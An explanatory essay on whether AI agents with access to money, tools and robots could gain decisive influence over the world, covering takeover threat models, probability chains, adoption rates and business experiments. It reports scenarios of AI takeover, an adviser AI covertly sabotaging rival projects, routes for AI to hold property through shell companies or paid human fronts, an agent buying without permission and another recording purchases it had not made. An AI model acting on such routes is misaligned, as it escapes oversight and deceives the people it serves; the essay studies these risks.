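# Could AI Systems with Access to the Economy and to Robots Gain Decisive Influence over the World?

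## What is the claim, and what counts as decisive influence?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a robot. Agents can already buy things, hire people and control machines. Some researchers argue that this access could keep growing until AI systems, or the people who command them, decide the most important questions about the world's future and nobody can overrule them. Others reply that the argument depends on too many unlikely steps. Lawmakers have begun to address the subject. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents of loss of control over an AI system, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk. However, there is little agreement on what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and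 colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that definitions differ even on whether people could regain control.

An AI system without a body could still act on the physical world by sending orders to machines or getting people to do the work. People often doubt the claim because software has no body and the computer it runs on can be switched off. This objection has real force against an isolated program, but much less against one that can control machines. Many of the world's actuators, which are devices such as motors, valves and robot arms that turn a signal into a physical effect, already take their orders from computers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, describes the millions of robots now in use, including self-driving cars and drones, as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could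 eventually be AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail as ways an AI system might get people to do its physical work, and *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives much the same answer to the objection that AI has no body.

The answer establishes only that software can affect the physical world, as a car's cruise control does. Most of the serious disagreement is about how much more an AI system would need to gain decisive influence over the world.

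### Three levels

Reach is the range of things an AI system can cause to happen through money, people, machines and devices. An agent that orders parts from a supplier, pays a workshop to assemble them and books a courier to deliver the result has a fair amount of reach. But nobody has lost any power to it, because the workshop can turn down the job and the bank can freeze the account. In Carlsmith's example of an easy correction, which belongs at this level, a laboratory notices that its AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down.

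Significant control is the ability to disrupt or steer something many people depend on, while others can still take that control back. Vermeer and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks there, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work within range of the blast, fire and chemicals, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. This would be a disaster, and repairs would be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who knew how to do them. But the United States would still have its government, its armed forces and its other ports.

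Decisive influence is the ability to settle the most important outcomes despite everyone else's opposition, in a way others cannot reverse. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) includes a scenario that shows an undramatic way an AI might gain it. Google starts to take strategic advice from an AI system. The advice is good, and the company grows until it is too powerful for society to restrain. Meanwhile, the AI writes code that people find hard to understand, and that code quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, while the AI is officially still an adviser.

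Stix and colleagues use a similar ladder, which sorts loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Its levels are "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable only with great effort) and "strict" loss of control (maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction). Their ladder measures damage, whereas decisive influence depends on who decides, and either can occur without the other. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a world in which AI systems hold political control over humanity but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They do not count this as an existential risk, but it would clearly be decisive influence.

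People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody in particular, so a city may lose control of its food supply while the national government keeps control of the country. Disruption alone can be enough to cause such a loss. After the attack on the ports, Los Angeles would have lost control of them even if no AI system were running them.

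### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The older term in this debate, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for an AI "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Sotala. The size of the lead required depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than being able to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

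The nearest historical case is probably the American lead in atomic weapons. According to the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, for some years from the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea never went beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the number of dead. Bostrom separates the advantage from the willingness to use it, but the essay combines them, arguing that a weapon its owner would never fire can hardly be decisive. Its test is whether an actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

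Decisive influence is looser than Bostrom's term in some ways and stricter in others. It is looser because it does not require a single winner. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or institution rules it. Many competing AI systems could leave people in that position. Decisive influence also does not require domination. An AI system that destroyed civilization and itself in one attack would dominate nothing, but it would have permanently decided civilization's future. The term is stricter because a lead only provides an opportunity to gain decisive influence. The American lead ended once the Soviet Union had its own bombers and missiles, and the outcome remained open.

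Sotala adds a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A catastrophe here means at least ten million deaths. This threshold matters because an AI system might act without waiting for a greater advantage. If two rival systems could each win given enough time, each has a reason to act first, even if its chances are poor. The result could be catastrophic and still fall short of decisive influence, because the survivors might contain the system.

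### Who would hold the influence

The holder of decisive influence could be one or more AI systems acting on their own goals. An AI system is misaligned when the goals it acts on differ from what its developers or users intend. The worry is that a capable planner with almost any long-term goal has a reason to acquire money, computing power and freedom from interference, because they are useful for achieving that goal.

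People could equally hold decisive influence. Vermeer and colleagues consider individual criminals, organized groups, hostile states and misaligned AI as possible controllers of hijacked robots. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks how long a person would need to stay in control, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee or a few days for a military coup. Aligning an AI system with its user offers no protection when the user is the one seizing power, because the system does exactly what that user wants. Influence held by people might also pass to an AI system. A small group that used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI with a great deal while having few people to monitor it, and a misaligned system could take advantage of that.

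Decisive influence may also have no holder. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power, through a long series of separate decisions to rely on AI, each sensible for whoever makes it. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarize, calls part of this "disenfranchisement", where AI systems come to play the key role in determining humanity's future. He distinguishes it from "domination", where AI systems actively exercise power over people, and from "incapacitation", where they undermine people's power to get what they want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes an assumption common to several gradual scenarios, that technical progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. If people who were losing influence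 could interrupt that progress, the process would be less smooth.

### The chain of conditions

The full version of the claim, in which AI systems with their own goals take the world from people who resist, needs a good deal to go right for the machines:

1. Access. Somebody has to connect the AI system to accounts, networks and machines, or it has to break in. Stix and colleagues split access into affordances, the opportunities for action that the surroundings offer, and permissions, the authority to use them.
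2. Skill. The system has to plan and carry out long tasks against resistance. It need not beat people at everything. Sotala writes of "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, which could make an otherwise unremarkable system dangerous.
3. Resources. The system needs money, computing power and labor, and has to get them in competition with everyone else who wants them.
4. Physical capacity. There must be enough actuators, or enough willing hands, for whatever the plan calls for. Carlsmith thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important, because control of them opens up many further choices about what to build.
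5. Independence from human upkeep. Data centers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI" describes the complete case, AI systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans were gone.
6. A route from resources to power. A rich company is not a government. Something has to convert wealth or machines into the ability to override other people, whether weapons, political influence or a dependence that nobody can afford to end.
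7. A motive or a directing hand. Either the system's own goals lead it to seek power, or a person points it that way.
8. Failure of those who would stop it. Governments, companies, security staff and other AI systems have to notice too late, respond too weakly or choose not to respond.

The last condition is easy to underrate. Carlsmith stresses that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the opposition as well as the attacker, and that the opposition would have its own AI and better means of detection than anyone has had before.

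Most routes don't require everything on the list. People who command AI systems provide the direction themselves, and often the access and starting capital too. They don't need machines that run without human upkeep, because they and their employees can do that work. They do need an AI system that obeys them and a way to get past anyone who would stop them. The gradual route requires neither a motive nor a seizure of power, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it doesn't require any single transformative advance in AI either. Owners hand over access and resources because doing so is profitable, and human workers may keep the machinery running throughout. This route still depends on people failing to stop it, which happens because nobody opposes any one step strongly enough.

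Some of the conditions may already be met even for an AI system with its own goals. It can hire people where it lacks robots. Its makers may release it for commercial reasons, or it may be in charge while still confined. Sotala gives the example of an adviser whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. A purely destructive route could take even fewer steps, since anyone with the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

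What an AI system would need depends on its goal. A RAND team that studied human extinction concluded in Scientific American that an AI system would need four things to cause it: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after people were gone. The attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. However, extinction is an unusually demanding goal. A system that sought only to govern would have strong reason to keep the people who maintain the power supply, so it might not need to be able to operate without them.

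### What a chain does to the odds

When a claim depends on several conditions, doubts about each one compound. If five conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, and learning whether one holds doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A person can therefore consistently think that each condition is as likely as not to hold and that the conclusion is improbable.

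But these conditions are unlikely to be independent. Very capable, cheap AI would make it easier to earn money, run robots and outwit defenders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives, and that each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 10% chance if it does not. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, which is about 30%, or nearly ten times the first answer. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 50%. Dependence can also lower the chance. Carlsmith expects early and visible failures to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, so meeting one condition could make a later one harder to meet, and the true figure would then be below 3%.

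Forecasters have run into this problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, asked a different question, whether AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including 60% for cheap, good robots, and got 0.4%. They admitted that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and named two errors to look for: overlooking parallel paths to the same result, and estimating each step's probability without assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. They concluded that they had made neither. The second error is hard to notice in one's own estimates. In the example with a common cause, the correct probabilities for the five steps in order are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and few people would guess that pattern from five conditions that each seem 50% likely on their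 own.

Carlsmith applied the same method to six premises about existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and got about 5%, then raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. Besides correlation, Carlsmith gives two reasons the result may be too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product almost automatically. The conclusion may also come true by a path that skips one of the premises, which makes the product a lower bound. But an argument with only one or two premises can hide steps that have to happen.

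In Cappelen and colleagues' model, humanity survives if any one of four layers of defense holds: technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI goals that spare humanity, or oversight that catches dangerous systems in time. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. An optimist who puts each layer's chance of failing at 10% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who puts it at 90% gets about 66%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each layer but by a factor of 6,561 for all four together. Here too the result depends heavily on whether the layers fail for separate reasons. For example, a race between companies could both make a ban harder to agree on and make oversight more careless.

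## Is it easier for software to act on the world than it used to be?

An AI agent can act only through things that somebody has connected to a network. Fifty years ago there were very few such things. Today they include banks, warehouses, machine shops and power stations. Suppose a pump in a small factory needs a new steel bracket in a shape that nobody sells, and a very capable program has to get it designed, made, delivered and bolted into place. No computer of 1975 could have run such a program, but imagining the same program attempting this in 1975, 1995 and 2026 shows what has changed around it.

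### One steel bracket in three different years

In 1975 the program would have needed people at every step. An employee would measure the pump and type the numbers into a terminal, the program would draw the bracket on a pen plotter, and an engineer would approve the drawing. Somebody would find a machine shop in a printed directory and telephone it. The program might have sent the order itself by telex, if its owners had wired the computer to a telex line. The shop's owner would want to know who was asking and whether they paid their bills, so a manager would sign a purchase order and later a check. Even in a shop with a computer-controlled cutting machine, a worker usually loaded the instructions by hand on punched paper tape. Delivery was already fairly good, since United Parcel Service reached every address in the 48 contiguous states that year. A driver would collect a signature, and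 a foreman would tell a mechanic to stop the pump and fit the bracket. All this would leave plenty of records, but on paper, in the filing cabinets of several organizations.

By 1995 the program could have contacted the shop by itself. Its best tool was probably a fax modem, which could send a drawing and a typed order to almost any business. Some shops also took design files by email or on disk. An estimator at the shop would still have worked out the price by hand, and would probably have called back to ask how precise the holes had to be. A person would have had to take that call, because a synthetic voice of the time was recognizably artificial. The company could have paid by reading out a card number. FedEx had put parcel tracking on the web the year before, so part of the record was now electronic, in addition to the faxes and the card statement. The foreman and the mechanic would have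 done the same work as in 1975.

In 2026 an employee can photograph the pump next to a ruler, and the program can turn the pictures and a few measurements into a three-dimensional design. It uploads the file to an online manufacturing service, whose software checks that a machine can cut the shape and often quotes a price within minutes. The service passes the job to a machine shop that may never deal with the customer. The program pays from an account that a person has given it, and the courier's system reports each scan of the parcel. The program may not have to persuade anybody until the bracket arrives. It could then find a mechanic through an online marketplace, but people still have to let the mechanic into the building, shut off the pump and tighten the bolts. The records are much fuller than before, and include the login, the design file, the payment, every scan and perhaps camera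 footage of the mechanic at the door.

Most of the time saved is in communication. Getting a price used to take days and now takes minutes, but cutting and shipping steel still takes days. The number of people who could question an order before work starts has also fallen, from five or six to one or two. That is for an ordinary bracket; a part with an obvious military use would fall under export rules and probably go to a human reviewer.

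### What changed around the program

Communication changed first. In 1975 the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, linked about 60 sites. The Pew Research Center found that 14% of American adults were online in 1995, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three quarters of humanity, were online in 2025. Payment changed more slowly. The Federal Reserve estimates that Americans wrote nearly 50 billion checks in 1995 and about 11 billion in 2021, as cards and electronic transfers took over.

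A firm that hires, instructs and pays remote workers it has never met is less likely to notice that one of them is software. According to the Census Bureau, 5.7% of American workers mostly worked from home in 2019 and 17.9% in 2021, and the share was still nearly 14% in 2023.

In 1975, companies already sold time on large computers over telephone lines, but customers needed a contract and a terminal. Amazon began renting virtual machines by the hour in 2006, to almost anyone with a credit card. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 19% of EU businesses with at least ten employees bought cloud services in 2014, and 45% in 2023. Ordering machined parts online is a much smaller trade. Xometry, one of the larger American marketplaces for these parts, reported about 68,000 active buyers at the end of 2024.

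Electricity companies were already controlling heavy equipment remotely in the 1970s, when they operated switches at distant substations over private lines that few outsiders could reach. Far more equipment is now connected, and to larger networks. Smart meters made up about 72% of American electricity meters in 2022, according to the Energy Information Administration. Many of them let the utility cut off a customer's supply remotely, which is one reason connected devices attract attackers.

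The newest change is a common format for programmable interfaces, which let one program give orders to another, for example to book a courier without filling in a web form. Since November 2024, developers have used this format, the Model Context Protocol, to publish interfaces for AI agents, so that an agent can use a new service without custom programming. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted about 4,900 public tools in this format in January 2025 and about 177,000 in February 2026.

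Apart from those tools, people built nearly all of this for other people and for ordinary software. AI agents can also use it, so AI became able to order from machine shops without anyone having to decide that it should.

### Criticality, access and permissions

A connection alone does not determine how much an AI system can do with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the risk of losing control of an AI system depends on its capabilities, its tendencies and its "deployment environment", meaning how it is used and the technical and institutional setting around it. They identify three features of that environment.

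Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing platforms. An agent that orders spare parts matters much more at a city's waterworks than at a car wash. Access means the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, including an internet connection, conversations with users and outside software tools. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as running code, making a payment or opening an account.

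An agent can have access without permission. For example, it may be able to load a supplier's checkout page even though its owner has forbidden it to buy anything. How much protection such a rule gives depends on what enforces it. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before buying things, but Stix and colleagues describe a case in which it made a purchase after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A bank that required the user to approve each payment would have stopped the purchase, regardless of how the agent was trained.

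Software gained access to the world over decades, as one industry after another went online, but a manager can change its permissions in an afternoon by altering a setting. Bengio and colleagues warn that when safeguards are costly or slow to develop, competition may push companies to give AI broader permissions or use it in more critical places. They judged in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

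### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people and institutions set the pace of change, however capable AI becomes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organizations to use those products, which takes a long time. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects.

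Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electrification hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners who installed electric power gained little. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. Some hospitals did adopt a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only gradually, as safety allowed.

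Narayanan and Kapoor's underlying argument is about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they add that many limits on AI lie outside the system itself, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

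The bracket errand runs into several limits of this kind. Somebody has to pass an identity check to open the payment account. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models could not reliably pass the identity check needed to rent cloud computing, though the test results they show are for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now old models. A contract also makes the customer responsible for the bill. If the pump breaks loose and injures a worker, a court will look for a person or company to hold liable, so the factory's owner has a reason to check the agent's design.

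Networks also make it easier to trace and stop an action. An investigator tracing the 1975 order would have had to visit several offices and read their files. Today a bank can freeze an account almost at once, and a manufacturing service can search all its orders for copies of the same design. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically, using new circuit breakers introduced after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor propose similar protections for AI, including monitoring, permissions limited to what the task requires, and systems designed so that people can reverse an action.

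Surveys of businesses give this view some support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025 but that their use of agents "remains early". The software company Salesforce closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform in a little over a year, but investors had hoped for faster adoption, according to Fortune (2025). AI use is also lowest in some of the industries that do the most physical work. In the United States, it ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to Bengio and colleagues.

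### How fast agents have gained access since 2025

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters when the boldest ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More generally, individuals have not waited for their employers. By May 2026, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

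Narayanan and Kapoor answered that figures like the one for doctors mix risky uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, and decisions matter more here than consultations. The AI Futures Project also concedes that adoption faces more barriers where it requires building robots and refitting factories, though it doubts these barriers are insurmountable.

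Whose adoption of AI matters depends on how influence is gained. If people lose influence gradually, caution among ordinary firms slows the whole process. That caution does much less to prevent a seizure of power, which might need only a few bold users in the right places. The AI Futures Project names AI laboratories, governments and armed forces as the adopters that matter most, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. They also accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. The remaining delays are physical. A biological attack, for example, still requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skill.

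Access has grown quickly since 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades, at least for work done on computers. Stein found that downloads of software packages containing agent tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of packages able to make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in the 13 months to February 2026.

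According to Stein, about half of downloads are now for general-purpose tools, many of which let an agent operate an ordinary web browser or computer. A business whose website already serves human customers doesn't have to rebuild anything for an agent to use it, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to redesign the factory for electricity. Stein also found that the share of newly published packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months, so the supply of tools depends less and less on how many programmers are free to write them.

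But developers may download a tool, try it once and forget it. About 90% of the downloads were for packages that mainly serve software development and other IT work. In high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to do less consequential tasks, such as processing medical images, rather than prescribing drugs. Stein's figures are therefore good evidence that agents have gained access quickly, but weak evidence of how much they do with it. The figures also exclude companies' private tools, which could be more powerful.

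How long an agent can work without help also matters, because a person who checks on it less often has fewer chances to stop it. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticized Google for poorly documenting a test in which its agents built an operating system for $916. They still counted the test as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Stix and colleagues expect such progress to erode the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Every limit on an agent also limits what it can do for its owner, so owners give up more by keeping those limits as agents become more useful.

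### Starting an action and controlling its result

Safety engineers often think of control as a loop. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and sensors report the result. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use this model to find where control can fail in systems that contain AI. They look for faults in every part of the loop and for delays between the parts.

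Sending the order for a bracket now costs the program almost nothing, but the steps that follow have improved much less. If one hole is three millimeters out of place, the program finds out when the mechanic complains, and a corrected bracket takes another week. It also has to trust the shop's paperwork about the steel. Until the bracket is installed, the bank, the manufacturing service, the courier and the factory's manager can each stop the job, and they have better records than they would have had in 1975. The program could compensate by ordering from several suppliers at once, since each extra attempt costs little more than the part itself, but a thousand orders would probably draw the attention of the bank's fraud department.

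It has clearly become easier since 1975 for a program to start something in the physical world. How much that helps depends on the aim. Sabotage may need only one command to get through and no cooperation afterward, but running a factory takes constant correction, so an AI system would need people or machines that kept following its orders.

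## Can AI agents earn and spend money on their own?

So far, AI agents are much better at spending money than at earning it. Earning matters because people and suppliers who keep following an AI system's orders will usually want to be paid. An agent that spends its owner's money can pay them only while the owner agrees. An agent that earned more than it cost to run could keep operating after its owner lost interest, and one that earned much more could buy computers and companies and hire people.

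### How an agent pays

The simplest way for an agent to handle money is to use somebody else's account. A person or company opens a bank account, passes the identity checks and gives the agent the login or card number. The owner can cancel the card, and the bank can freeze the account by its own decision or under a court order. The bank may not know that software is making the payments.

Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in April 2025 that let shops and banks tell an agent's purchase from a person's. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for one agent and within limits the cardholder sets, such as a maximum price. The cardholder, the bank that issued the card and the network can each cancel the token without cancelling the card.

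Software can create a cryptocurrency wallet in under a second, without a bank or an identity check. The wallet is essentially a secret key, and anyone who has the key can spend the money. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent pay from such a wallet while it browses. When the agent requests something from a website, such as weather data, the website replies with the web error code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. A service then checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the website sends the data.

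Most x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins at any address, and in August 2022 it froze about $75,000 at addresses belonging to Tornado Cash, a service under American sanctions. Bitcoin has no issuer who can do this. Exchanges can refuse to turn stolen coins into dollars, but thieves often move faster. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and two months later Bybit's chief executive said less than 4% of it had been frozen.

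A human thief can memorize a key or hide it in a drawer, but an AI agent has to store its key where it can read it, usually on a rented computer. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key or switch the agent off.

### Who owns the money

Only legal persons, meaning humans and organizations such as companies, can own property, so software cannot. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows software to make a contract that no human has reviewed. However, the contract binds the people or companies that use the software, so when an agent buys something, its owner has bought it.

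Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that explicitly deny legal personhood to AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause, but the Commission never proposed one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because a system with something to lose and a lawful way to get more has less to gain from fighting people.

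An AI system might get most of the benefits of ownership without any new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern suggested in 2014 that a person could found a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resign as its only member. Under the model law that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks a founder could word the agreement to avoid this or set up two companies that own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes this way. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, thinks such companies are possible and that states competing for incorporation fees have little reason to forbid them.

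A company with no humans would struggle to open a bank account, because American banks have to identify a human who controls each company they serve. But that human could be someone paid a monthly fee to sign whatever the AI agent produces. This arrangement wouldn't depend on an unusual interpretation of company law, and from outside it would look like an ordinary small business. The agent would have less control than an owner, because the person could empty the account or talk to the police.

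### What agents have earned so far

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

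In a second phase with newer models, Anthropic gave the agent software for keeping track of customers and installed machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Less friendly customers were harder to handle. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running a similar machine to give away its whole stock, and bankrupted the business.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. In the first edition, in early 2025, the best models made money on average, but some runs collapsed. In one, the agent decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The current edition, Vending-Bench 2, gives each model $500 to run the business for a simulated year, during which some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6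 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led by July 2026, with an average of $11,182 over five runs. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that early visitors found many candles and no price tags. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reported early revenue of only $2,000.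 The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The company's café in Stockholm opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account of the café's first two weeks. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that Mona had arranged electricity, internet, permits for outdoor tables and accounts with wholesalers. But by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, saying that Mona lost track of old orders once they fell outside it. In November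 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that on many days the computing for Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

Many cafés run by people lose money in their first year too. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said that humans probably couldn't run the office vending machine much better than the agent did (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He guessed that AI was two years from being able to run something like Walmart. He was speaking at a Fortune conference, where another Andon Labs agent was assigned to buy supplies for attendees. In the run-up to the event, that agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then bought everything in a rush the night before.

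Newer models have not solved the problem. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs started 15 online businesses and had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon run five each. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. It made no sales. Three days is a short time to find customers, and the rules forbade contacting strangers to sell to them. Still, these were some of the best models available, and apart from time, they had everything a human would need to start a small online business.

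### Freelance work and long tasks

An agent might do better by working for clients, who have already decided what is worth paying for. The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. On average, a project took a person 28.9 hours and was worth about $633, though half were worth $200 or less, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

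The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in late 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%. Some failures would have angered a client. Asked for a rendering of a bathroom from a 3D model, GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The test leaves out finding the client, agreeing on the job and dealing with complaints. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on tests like this would not show that AI could do a whole digital profession.

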